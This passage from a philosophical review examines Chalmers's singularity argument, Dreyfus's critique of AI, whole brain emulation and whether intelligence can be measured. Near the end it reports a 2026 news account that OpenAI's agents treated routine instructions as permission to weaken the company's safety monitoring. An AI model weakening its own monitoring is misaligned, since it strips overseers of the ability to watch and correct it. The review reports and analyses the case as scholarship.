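| 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on (each gain a tenth smaller than the last) | Never | Never | About 2.65 times the starting level |

McDermott objected to the induction using series like the one in the last row. If each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before, intelligence reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it improves on its maker by at least a fixed amount. The reply is correct, but the disagreement is then about whether anyone will be able to build such machines.

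In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) gives an example of self-improvement whose gains run out. A programmer runs an optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster, on its own code. The first pass might make the compiler, say, 20% more efficient and the second another 3%, for a combined gain of about 24%. After a few more passes, there would be nothing left to gain.

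Shrinking gains do not always imply a ceiling, though. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, points to the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually exceeds any number although its terms shrink towards zero. He is right about the mathematics, and the row of the table with gains of 10%, 5% and 3.3% follows this pattern. But growth without a ceiling can still be far too slow to be an explosion. At one generation a day, six billion generations would take more than 16 million years.

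The number of generations also doesn't determine how long the process would take. Chalmers gets from the induction to "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. For 49 generations to fit into thirty years, each must average a little over seven months. If generations become short quickly enough, even the second row of the table could describe an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a fixed gain per generation can produce growth towards infinity at a finite date if the time per generation shrinks towards zero. So an explosion does not strictly require proportionality, and proportionality leads to a fast explosion only if generations are short.

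### Why believe in proportionality?

Chalmers says little in favour of the thesis. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so that the next generation gains significantly more than 10%. He also compares Turing with an average human. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet it seems to have led to a large difference in what they designed, "a computer" for Turing and "nothing of importance" for the average human.

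He also considers whether improvement by small steps could end at a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse. He thinks this is less likely because a design can vary in enormously many ways, so some small change should usually improve it. Designers can also jump to a promising but quite different design without going through the intermediate ones.

After Chalmers discussed the argument at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience parodied it. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggests that it may be impossible to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not have pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the brain might make the gains shrink. If so, proportionality fails for teaching, and we can't determine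 from the form of Good's argument whether it also fails for machine design without evidence about machine design itself.

Thorstad argues that Turing's case does not supply that evidence. It is a single observation from the very early history of computing, when the easiest discoveries had yet to be made and designers had met few bottlenecks. Sceptics would also expect rapid progress under those conditions. They deny that proportionality would keep holding through a long process of self-improvement, not that it held at some point in the history of AI. Since the thesis need not hold forever, Chalmers could answer that 49 generations is not very long, but one early success is hardly evidence that proportionality would hold for that many generations in a row.

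Thorstad's other objection is that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. The thesis says that more intelligent beings are better designers, but Turing stood out in the example for his design ability. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing a computer. If so, greater intelligence does not always come with greater design ability, and the example gives no reason to think that raising one will raise the other in proportion.

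An obvious repair is to read the example as being about design ability instead of intelligence. Chalmers shows that his argument works for any ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of it, and he suggests programming as a candidate. Thorstad considers this repair and finds two new problems. First, it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything, so a small difference between designers may have made no difference to their machines' design ability. Second, it is not obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, and his machines are good evidence that it was large.

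These objections defeat the example, but they don't settle whether the thesis is true. Thorstad has separate reasons for thinking the thesis will eventually fail, mainly that research tends to become harder as it goes on.

Chalmers's 2012 reply to his commentators came out twelve years before Thorstad's article, so it does not answer him directly. In it, Chalmers calls proportionality "the key issue" and is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. He admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, but says he would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to exhausting the possible designs for a mind. This point counts against the idea that we are near a ceiling on intelligence, but it does not show that machines could approach a distant ceiling at a steady rate.

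The best answer to Thorstad in Chalmers's 2012 reply is a fallback argument that doesn't rely on proportionality. Even if intelligence stops rising soon after AI+, machines could still become faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what took the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses five years. He thinks this being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, if not mice, and that the result would be something quite close to a singularity.

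The fallback avoids both of Thorstad's objections, but replaces an assumption about intelligence with one about hardware. To do five years of work in one second, a team of simulated geniuses the size of the original one would have to work about 158 million times as fast as people do, and Chalmers does not explain where the hardware for this would come from. A much smaller increase in speed would still matter. At a thousand times human speed, five years of work would take less than two days if none of it had to wait for experiments or factories.

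Sandberg's extended abstract *Models of singularity* (2011) gives the fallback some support. It concludes that extremely rapid growth is likely if mental capital, in people or machines, becomes relatively cheap to copy. Copying a mind increases the amount of thinking that gets done but does not make the mind more intelligent, so this finding does not directly support the claim that machines will become as far superior to us as we are to mice.

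More recent defenders have also moved towards weaker claims. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend both a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis, but argue that the weak version is easier to defend against critics such as Thorstad and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

### What could prevent a singularity

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles are reasons why no ability would amplify itself as the argument requires. We might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, we might be unable to create anything more intelligent than ourselves, or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. He considers shrinking gains perhaps the most serious of these.

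A correlation obstacle would arise if some ability exploded without bringing with it the abilities we care about. Machines might become much better at programming without improving at science, diplomacy or war. How far such abilities go together in machines is an open question, and the answer may differ from the one for humans. But Chalmers adds that a machine could be a poor scientist and still be good at designing scientists. Even happiness might increase in this way, since a better designer may be better at creating happy machines even if it is no happier itself.

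Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters of the original argument, which keep an existing ability from being used. They include unfavourable situations, such as disasters and shortages of resources, and motives, such as a lack of interest or a determination to prevent superintelligence. They affect the argument differently from the other obstacles. If gains in intelligence shrink too quickly, the amplification premise is false. But if every government successfully bans the research, all three premises may still be true, because they describe only what happens absent defeaters.

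Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. He does not argue for this separately, but his discussion of the alternatives suggests why. He cannot rule out a war or a technological accident that stops progress altogether. He expects the foreseeable supply of resources such as energy to last for many generations of AI+, which would probably find new ways to use them, although most feedback loops in nature do end when resources run out. Motives, by contrast, could interfere at every stage. As the event approaches, most people might decide they do not want it, and governments could use law, money or military force to prevent it. The machines might not want it either. Their designers could make them unwilling to build successors, or they might be intelligent enough to realise that a successor would not be in their interests.

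It is less clear that prevention would last. If the first AI+ greatly valued creating more intelligent machines, it alone could be enough to start the process. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to stop AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

In his 2012 commentary, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine that would stop anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary machine would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. Enormous international coordination might solve this problem, but one breakaway project could undo it.

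Chalmers ended his 2010 discussion by saying it was far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. Someone could accept his premises but disagree about this, and think a singularity unlikely simply because they expect people to prevent it.

### Who disputes which premise

The main critics focus on different premises. Dreyfus doubted there was any reason to expect human-level AI. His warning about first steps also applies to later growth, and Thorstad cites him when objecting to Chalmers's use of a single early success. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He also allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge, so AI+ is not really his target.

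Yampolskiy's position is harder to classify. In 2015 he called it a fundamental open problem whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one, and wrote that the mere possibility of recursively self-improving software "remains unproven". Two years later he examined six objections to a singularity from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, several of which Yampolskiy had made himself. He found that they might be weaker than they first appeared, and leaned towards thinking that a singularity would happen.

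| | There will be AI | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Doubts | No clear position | Doubts that early success is a guide to later progress |
| Sandberg | Thinks emulation may be possible within decades | No clear position | Expects very rapid growth if minds become cheap to copy |
| Yampolskiy | Leans towards accepting | Leans towards accepting, but calls it an open problem | Leans towards accepting, but calls it unproven |
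| Bostrom | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, and expects a fast or moderate takeoff |
| Chalmers | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, with reservations about proportionality |
| Thorstad | Grants for the sake of argument | Does not dispute | Denies |

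## Whether machines can reach human-level intelligence: Dreyfus and Sandberg

Chalmers's first premise is that there will be human-level AI. Dreyfus had been attacking predictions of this kind for 46 years when he spoke in Thessaloniki. His early work explains why he thought one method of building AI would fail. His conference paper, published in 2012, criticizes how AI researchers predict success, whatever their method. Sandberg studied copying a brain, a method that avoids most of the early criticism because it needs no theory of how thinking works.

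### Skill, relevance and common sense

Dreyfus published "Alchemy and AI" for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1965, when AI researchers were very confident. According to the philosopher Brey (2001), Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do any human task by 1985, and Marvin Minsky expected in 1967 that the field would reach all its important goals within a generation.

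Their confidence came partly from a theory of the mind. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell held that brains and computers are both intelligent because they manipulate symbols according to formal rules. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, trace this idea to Descartes, Hobbes and Leibniz. If the theory is right, people can build a mind by writing down enough facts and rules for combining them. This approach is called symbolic AI.

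Dreyfus thought that much of what people know does not have this form. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described how people cope with the everyday world. Masís, in *The Primacy of Phenomenology Over Cognitivism*, quotes his example of a chair. To recognise a chair, someone has to understand how it relates to other objects and to people, which involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture and people's tendency to get tired. None of these facts is easier to isolate and define than the chair itself, and people don't look them up before sitting down. Similarly, Dreyfus observed that good chess players "zero in" on one part of the position instead of working out every move from scratch.

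The difficulty is building a machine that can tell which facts are relevant. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magical powers can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context. Dreyfus's 1965 example was betting on a horse race. A horse's past form usually matters most, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A program cannot check every fact that might matter, and if it ignores some kinds of fact to save time, it will sometimes miss the one that determines the result.

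Minsky proposed giving computers "frames", descriptions of typical situations that list what is normally relevant in each. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, replied that this leads to a regress. Before a program can use the frame for a birthday party, it has to recognise that it is at one. To do that, it needs another frame listing which facts are relevant to recognising parties, and so on. There is no "frame of all frames" to stop the regress, as Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* puts it. Dreyfus thought people never face this regress because they are always already in a situation where their bodies, needs and habits make certain things stand out.

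In 1965 Dreyfus also sorted problems by how well machines could handle them. The table follows White's (2019) summary in *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"*, except for one example, undecidable mathematics, which comes from Dreyfus's own definition.

| Kind of problem | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Looking up words in a dictionary, finding a way through a maze by trial and error | Machines can do it |
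| Simple formal | Games that a computer can calculate fully, proofs under explicit constraints | Machines can do it |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, undecidable areas of mathematics | Machines can do part of it |
| Non-formal | Translating language in context, recognising distorted patterns, finding structure in an open-ended problem | Machines cannot do it in principle |

Much of this criticism applies only to symbolic AI. A rival group of researchers had tried to model the brain, using networks of simple units that learn from examples. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt trained such a network, the perceptron, to classify patterns without being given rules for telling them apart. By 1970 this research had lost almost all its funding. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in 1988 that the field had abandoned it too early, partly because of a philosophical prejudice in favour of breaking everything down into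 elements.

Dreyfus did not expect networks to succeed, however. In 1992 he wrote that the revived approach was probably just "getting its deserved chance to fail". He told the story of a network the military trained to spot tanks in a forest. It did well on the first set of photographs, including some it had not seen in training, but failed on a new set. The first photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus concluded that a network will generalise as we do only if it shares our common-sense understanding of the world. He was more certain that symbolic AI was finished. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he called the book "a view of a bygone period of history".

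### The first step fallacy

Dreyfus's argument in the 2012 paper does not depend on any theory of the mind. He took it from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had accused AI researchers of the "first step fallacy", treating an early success as the start of a clear path to the goal. Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

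Dreyfus presented the history of AI as a series of such steps, which Masís lists. Newell and Simon's early programs solved puzzles and proved theorems in elementary logic, and Simon announced that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Programmers working under Minsky then tried to supply common sense by recording the facts relevant to everyday situations. Later, researchers turned to expert systems, which stored specialist knowledge and avoided the problem of everyday situations.

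A later project set out to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which ended up in a museum. White notes that Dreyfus was especially disappointed that nobody involved had published an account of why it failed. Dennett, who was connected with the project, blamed a "lack of graduate students". Douglas Lenat's CYC project tried to capture common sense in a database of tens of millions of entries. Dreyfus's last case was the singularity, which he thought went even further beyond the evidence.

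The reasoning he attacked has this form:

1. A method has succeeded at some early tasks.
2. These tasks lie on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, and the method can follow the path to the end.
3. Therefore, the method will reach human-level intelligence.

Forecasters tend to state the first and third steps and take the second for granted. Dreyfus argues that early success is not enough to establish the second step, since a method may solve the easy cases because they lack whatever makes the hard cases hard. Symbolic programs did well in "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which programmers had defined every object and event in advance. This was no evidence that they could cope with the real world, where objects and events are not defined in advance.

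The argument undercuts a prediction of success, but it does not show that the goal is out of reach. People reached the moon by rocket, even though climbing trees could never have taken them there. Past failures are also a poor basis for predicting that the next method will fail, especially if it works differently. If a method overcomes several different obstacles that its critics expected to stop it, that is evidence, though far from proof, that it will keep making progress.

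Dreyfus went further when he wrote that there was "no reason to think that we are making progress towards AI". To show that, he would have had to argue that each success was irrelevant to intelligence, not just insufficient. He also complained that it had not occurred to Chalmers that the argument first needs a successful AI program. The complaint is unfair, because this requirement is Chalmers's equivalence premise. Chalmers defends the premise by appealing to evolution and to the possibility of copying the brain, and neither argument extrapolates from what AI programs have done.

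### How well did his predictions do?

Seymour Papert, who ran an AI laboratory at MIT with Minsky, wrote a long and hostile reply to Dreyfus's early articles, titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that computers are limited in principle, that AI had stagnated, and that researchers had already nearly reached the limit.

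Papert used the horse race example to argue against Dreyfus's claim that machine intelligence is limited in principle. No human gambler considers every fact that might affect a race, and gamblers often lose. The example therefore shows at most that a machine cannot have infallible judgement, which ordinary human intelligence does not require. Papert added that a proof that some limit exists is useless to researchers unless it also shows where the limit is.

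Papert denied that AI had stagnated. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, so Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which won easily. Papert also thought that outsiders mistook a maturing science for a stagnant one. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. Papert was probably too confident about AI's progress. A 1972 review by James Lighthill, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, found that most people in AI and related fields were disappointed by the previous 25 years.

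Dreyfus's claim that the limit was near fared worst. He had predicted that significant progress on the last two kinds of problem in the table would require "computers of an entirely different sort", whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit had already failed once. If it did not, Dreyfus was denying only that machines would become superhuman, which did not count against researchers who wanted them to match people.

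Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the 1950s and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. Capacity turned out to be important in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second and did not need to zero in on the right part of the board as Kasparov did. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but that does not mean a machine has to play the same way.

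In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh were much kinder to the 1965 paper. They think Dreyfus was right that the optimism of the time would fade, that good chess computers were still a long way off, that context and unconscious processing were important, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. They think he was wrong to distrust heuristics (rules of thumb that narrow a search) and to believe that AI might be near its limit. By the time they wrote, computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In their view, his main mistake was to push his predictions to extremes. He also failed to foresee that researchers would invent new methods to overcome the problems he had described.

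A commenter on the post compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock, because someone who always says "no" will often be right about a young technology. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given the correct reasons. This is a good defence of what Dreyfus wrote about ambiguity and context, where he explained in advance why programs would struggle. It does not support his longer-range predictions, because he wrongly inferred that digital computers could not overcome these obstacles.

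### Copying a brain without understanding it

Dreyfus accused AI researchers of confusing two kinds of rule that Turing had distinguished. "Stop if you see red lights" is a rule of conduct that a person can consciously follow. "If you pinch him he will squeak" describes what a body does, whether or not the person follows any rule. The brain obeys the laws of physics, but that does not mean people think by applying rules to symbols.

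Whole brain emulation relies on this distinction. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) describes how engineers might scan a particular brain in detail and build software that behaves in essentially the same way. The software would need rules for how brain cells affect one another, but none about chairs or horse races. If the original brain could tell which facts about a race mattered, an accurate copy should be able to as well, even if nobody could explain how. Dreyfus had allowed for this possibility in the 1960s, when he accepted that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behaviour and denied only that a digital computer could do the same.

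Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and divides the work into three stages. In the first, scanning, technicians would chemically preserve a brain, cut it into thin pieces and image them under a microscope. Most participants thought this would require a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, so the scan would have around a thousand billion billion points. At one byte per point, it would fill about a billion one-terabyte drives.

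Next, software has to interpret the images. It must correct distortions, trace each cell through the slices, find the synapses (the connections between cells), identify cell types and estimate how strongly each synapse acts. The result is a database of the brain's parts and connections.

In the last stage, a computer runs a mathematical model of all these parts together. It also has to simulate enough of a body and its surroundings for the brain to have something to perceive and control.

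How much detail the model needs is an open question. The report lists eleven levels of detail, from broad descriptions of mental processes down to quantum interactions within molecules. In an informal poll, most participants thought an emulation would work somewhere between levels four and six. At level four, the model records when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses. Level five adds electrical details such as voltages and ion channels, and level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Two participants thought an emulation might at first have to model the states or positions of protein complexes.

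The method depends on six assumptions about brains and computers:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Computability | A computer can calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour |
| Non-organicism | Scientists need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole |
| Scale separation | Below some level of detail, the exact behaviour of the smaller parts makes no difference to the larger ones |
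| Component tractability | Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them |
| Simulation tractability | Engineers can build a computer powerful enough to run the whole simulation |
| Brain-centredness | The computer needs to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body |

Sandberg and Bostrom consider it a basic uncertainty whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking the small-scale details. Physicists can predict how a laser beam behaves without following every atom, but in turbulent water small eddies affect large ones. If the brain is like turbulent water, emulation may be impossible. It is also uncertain whether images can reveal what a synapse does, since electron microscopes show the shape and position of synapses but little about their chemical state. Funding would help with scanning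 and computing power, but would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

### Objections to emulation

Dreyfus had anticipated the proposal to simulate the brain as a physical system. According to Masís, Dreyfus replied by citing the physicist Hans Bremermann's estimate that even a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits. Dreyfus suggested that the laws of physics might therefore rule out the enormous calculations needed to simulate a brain.

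Bremermann's limit is a serious obstacle to methods that search every possibility, because the number of possibilities can easily exceed 10⁹³. It matters much less to emulation if scale separation holds. A model of neurons and synapses has to update each of them many times a second, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to their number, not exponentially as in an exhaustive search. Sandberg and Bostrom agree with Dreyfus about the extreme case, since they say that simulating every quantum interaction may be fundamentally infeasible. They disagree with him about whether emulating a brain would require this, and only experiments on real nervous systems can settle the question.

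Chaos raises a different problem. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until two nearly identical copies behave very differently. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so no scan could be accurate enough to predict what a particular person would do next year. The report replies that emulation does not require such predictions, because an emulation only has to behave in ways the original might have. Real brains are noisy, and the same person might have acted differently if some of that noise had been different.

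The first step fallacy might also apply to emulation. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists published a complete map of the worm's neural connections in 1986, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom reported that scientists still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior. The worm map might be no more of a step towards emulating a human brain than Newell and Simon's puzzle-solving programs were towards common sense.

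The report answers this better than the early AI researchers did, because it states the assumptions they left unstated and proposes tests for them. Researchers would emulate a worm or another simple animal first, then an insect or a snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human. They could train an insect or snail before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. If scale separation fails, researchers should find out well before anyone tries to copy a person. The philosopher Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, also suggests that work on emulation could help philosophical research, since the success of emulation depends on philosophical assumptions.

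In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran a model many times with different guesses about computing power, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of brain emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all. Emulation therefore supports Chalmers's claim that human-level AI will arrive within centuries much better than it supports any claim about the next few years.

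### What the systems of 2026 have settled

The leading AI systems of 2026 descend from the learning networks that Rosenblatt championed, but they have many layers and vastly more training data. They are not collections of hand-written rules or copies of a brain. Papert was wrong about such networks. In their 1969 book, he and Minsky gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and the book helped to end perceptron research.

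These systems have refuted Dreyfus's prediction that significant progress on complex formal problems would require a non-digital computer. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Nobody can find such a proof by checking every possibility, so the models had to pick out promising ideas from an unlimited number of useless ones, which is close to the ability Dreyfus called zeroing in.

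The proof was not an isolated success of the kind Bar-Hillel warned about. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong author djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

AI systems can also do long and demanding software work. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. An earlier project to verify a single operating system kernel took 20 person-years. The properties and programs differ, so the speeds can't be compared directly, but the earlier project gives an idea of how difficult such work used to be.

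There is now clear reason to think that AI is making progress. Writing in 2016 or later, Masís, who is sympathetic to Dreyfus, could still call progress towards human-like machine intelligence "so far negligible". AI's performance on most of the tasks that people then regarded as signs of intelligence would no longer support that judgement.

Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI has held up much better. Researchers got machines to handle ordinary language by training networks on enormous numbers of examples, not by writing down common sense one fact at a time, as CYC tried to do. Nobody has a complete list of what the networks learned. Someone could accept everything Dreyfus said about chairs and birthday parties and conclude only that programmers were right to stop writing rules.

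A weaker form of his worry about networks also still holds. The network in the tank story learned something that fitted its training photographs but was not what its makers wanted. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A sensible employee would probably have known that the instructions did not go that far. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, so we cannot be sure that the agents misjudged what was relevant. But the cases show that a very capable system can still fail to share our sense of what an instruction covers.

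The first step fallacy is now most relevant to the difference between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but it is much harder to check whether a research project was worth starting or whether a policy was wise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Someone inspired by Dreyfus could argue that success in mathematics is not progress towards open-ended judgement, which needs something else. This claim is much narrower than the one Dreyfus made in 1965, and the history of chess is a reason to be cautious about it, but more proofs by AI will not refute it. The best test would be how well AI systems do on long projects in which nobody has defined the goal precisely in advance.

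Machines can do a great deal of intellectual work, such as writing proofs and programs, without a human body. This counts against any claim that all intelligence needs one, but it does not show that a machine could match a nurse or a carpenter at work that depends on physical skill. A lack of physical skill matters less to Good's argument than to Dreyfus's picture of human life, since a machine without it may still be able to design a better machine. It would slow that process mainly where design depends on physical work, such as building chip factories and running laboratory experiments.

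The success of learning networks also eases the tension between Chalmers's first two premises. The best evidence that human-level AI is possible now comes from machine learning, which he counts as extendible, rather than from emulation, which he does not.

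## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can explode

If an AI system proves famous theorems but does less well on open-ended tasks, it is hard to say whether it is more intelligent than a person, and harder to say by how much. Yet every growth rate discussed so far depends on expressing intelligence as a number.

### Ranking and measuring

Good's definition needs very little measurement, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human in every intellectual activity and so ranks above them however we weight the activities. Machines that are ahead in some activities and behind in others are harder to rank. We have to decide how much each activity counts, and different weights can produce different rankings.

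According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the first human-level machines will surpass us at many tasks, because today's systems already do. The paper avoids most of the problem this poses for defining superintelligence by setting a very high bar. A superintelligent machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in about a tenth of the time.

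To say that each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, we need a unit of intelligence, and a ranking doesn't provide one. An IQ score, for example, shows how someone's test results compare with other people's, so a person with an IQ of 110 isn't necessarily 10% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100.

Whether the argument for an explosion succeeds can depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithm. The proportionality thesis holds in the earlier series, where each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker and 49 generations produce a hundredfold rise. If the same machines are measured on a logarithmic scale, adjusted so that the first step is still a 10% gain, each later step adds the same amount as the first. The thesis then fails, and the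 last machine is only about six times as intelligent as a human.

To prevent anyone from winning the argument by choosing a convenient scale, Chalmers allows only measures that fit our intuitive judgements, so that a hundredfold increase would amount to something we'd reasonably call superintelligence. But intuition is a poor guide to the size of individual steps. Most of us would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than we are, but few could say whether he was 1.1 times or twice as intelligent.

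### Doubts about general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which gives psychologists a reason to treat human intelligence as one thing. Many researchers attribute this correlation to a general intelligence they call *g*. Critics reply that no single ability deserves to be called general intelligence, or that the correlation may not extend to machines. Thorstad lists Prinz, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen among those who question the concept of general intelligence or its use in this argument.

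In his 2012 reply, Chalmers reports that Heylighen and Nunn both think intelligence is more than information processing. Heylighen emphasises the body and Nunn culture, and each fears that AI will leave that factor out. Chalmers answers that engineers could give an AI system a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a body and a culture along with a brain. Heylighen also suggests that values depend on a rich environment, and that machines without values would improve more and more slowly until they levelled off. Chalmers replies that a machine with such an environment would not have this problem.

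These replies show that the need for a body and a culture does not rule out an explosion, but it might slow one down. Children take years to learn from the people and things around them. If each generation of machines had to learn this way, it could not build its successor in a week unless it learned much faster than we do or grew up in a fast simulation. Chalmers concedes that simulating the surroundings may take more resources than simulating a brain alone.

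Adding a body also doesn't answer the objection that "intelligence" is a name for many unrelated abilities. Dennett raised a similar worry that any scale people devise to measure intelligence will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers responds that such a scale would at least capture something we care about. This is true, but the abilities we care about may not be the ones that help a machine build a better machine.

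### Replacing intelligence with other abilities

Chalmers avoids this problem by separating the two roles. He replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is any ability that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is an ability we care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and increasing G enough must be able to produce certain small increases in H. If we can also build systems with more G than we have, then G will explode unless something prevents it, and Chalmers concludes that H will explode too.

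A sceptic can no longer defeat the new version of the argument by denying that general intelligence exists, since G might be programming ability, which we can test without settling what intelligence is. It also makes clear that an explosion in one ability matters to us only through its effects on other abilities.

Someone still has to find a unit for G, because "a proportionate increase in programming ability" depends on the scale just as "a proportionate increase in intelligence" does. They also have to show how quickly H rises with G. Suppose G is programming ability, H is scientific ability, and H goes up by one point whenever G goes up tenfold. A thousandfold rise in programming ability would then add only three points of scientific ability. H would keep growing as long as G did, but we might not call it an explosion.

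The two abilities might also fail to increase together, as in Chalmers's correlation obstacles. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that much recent progress in AI relies on training with answers that a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off even if a system had unlimited computing power.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

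Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees with most of what Chalmers says but asks what an explosion of intelligence would be. He doubts that speed alone would make anything more intelligent, even if computers could become faster without limit. Walsh makes the same point by saying that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks, an example that the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) repeats.

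More speed helps a mind that can use it. Deep Blue played better chess because it could examine more positions. Hutter notes that many algorithms give better answers with more computing power, though in realistic learning problems they often stop improving before reaching the best possible answer.

To see when speed would amount to intelligence, Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. He calls them insiders and the ordinary humans watching them outsiders. What each group sees depends on how the extra computing power is used.

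| Use of extra computing power | What insiders would notice | What outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the minds and their virtual world equally | Nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down | A society that speeds up until they cannot follow it |
| Speeding up only the minds | Slower surroundings, with more time to think about each observation | Better decisions, perhaps up to a limit set by the available information |
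| Adding more minds at the same speed | A larger society in which no individual is more intelligent | Faster invention, and perhaps a more intelligent society as a whole |

If the whole virtual world ran a thousand times as fast as ours, insiders would experience an ordinary year in less than nine hours of outside time. Outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might eventually see nothing they recognised as intelligence.

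Outsiders would see this if the insiders used a fixed amount of matter more and more efficiently. If the insiders instead turned more and more matter into computers, outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would probably have to flee. Hutter argues that outsiders would not see intelligence rise without limit in either case. Insiders might not notice an explosion either, so he asks in what sense one would have happened.

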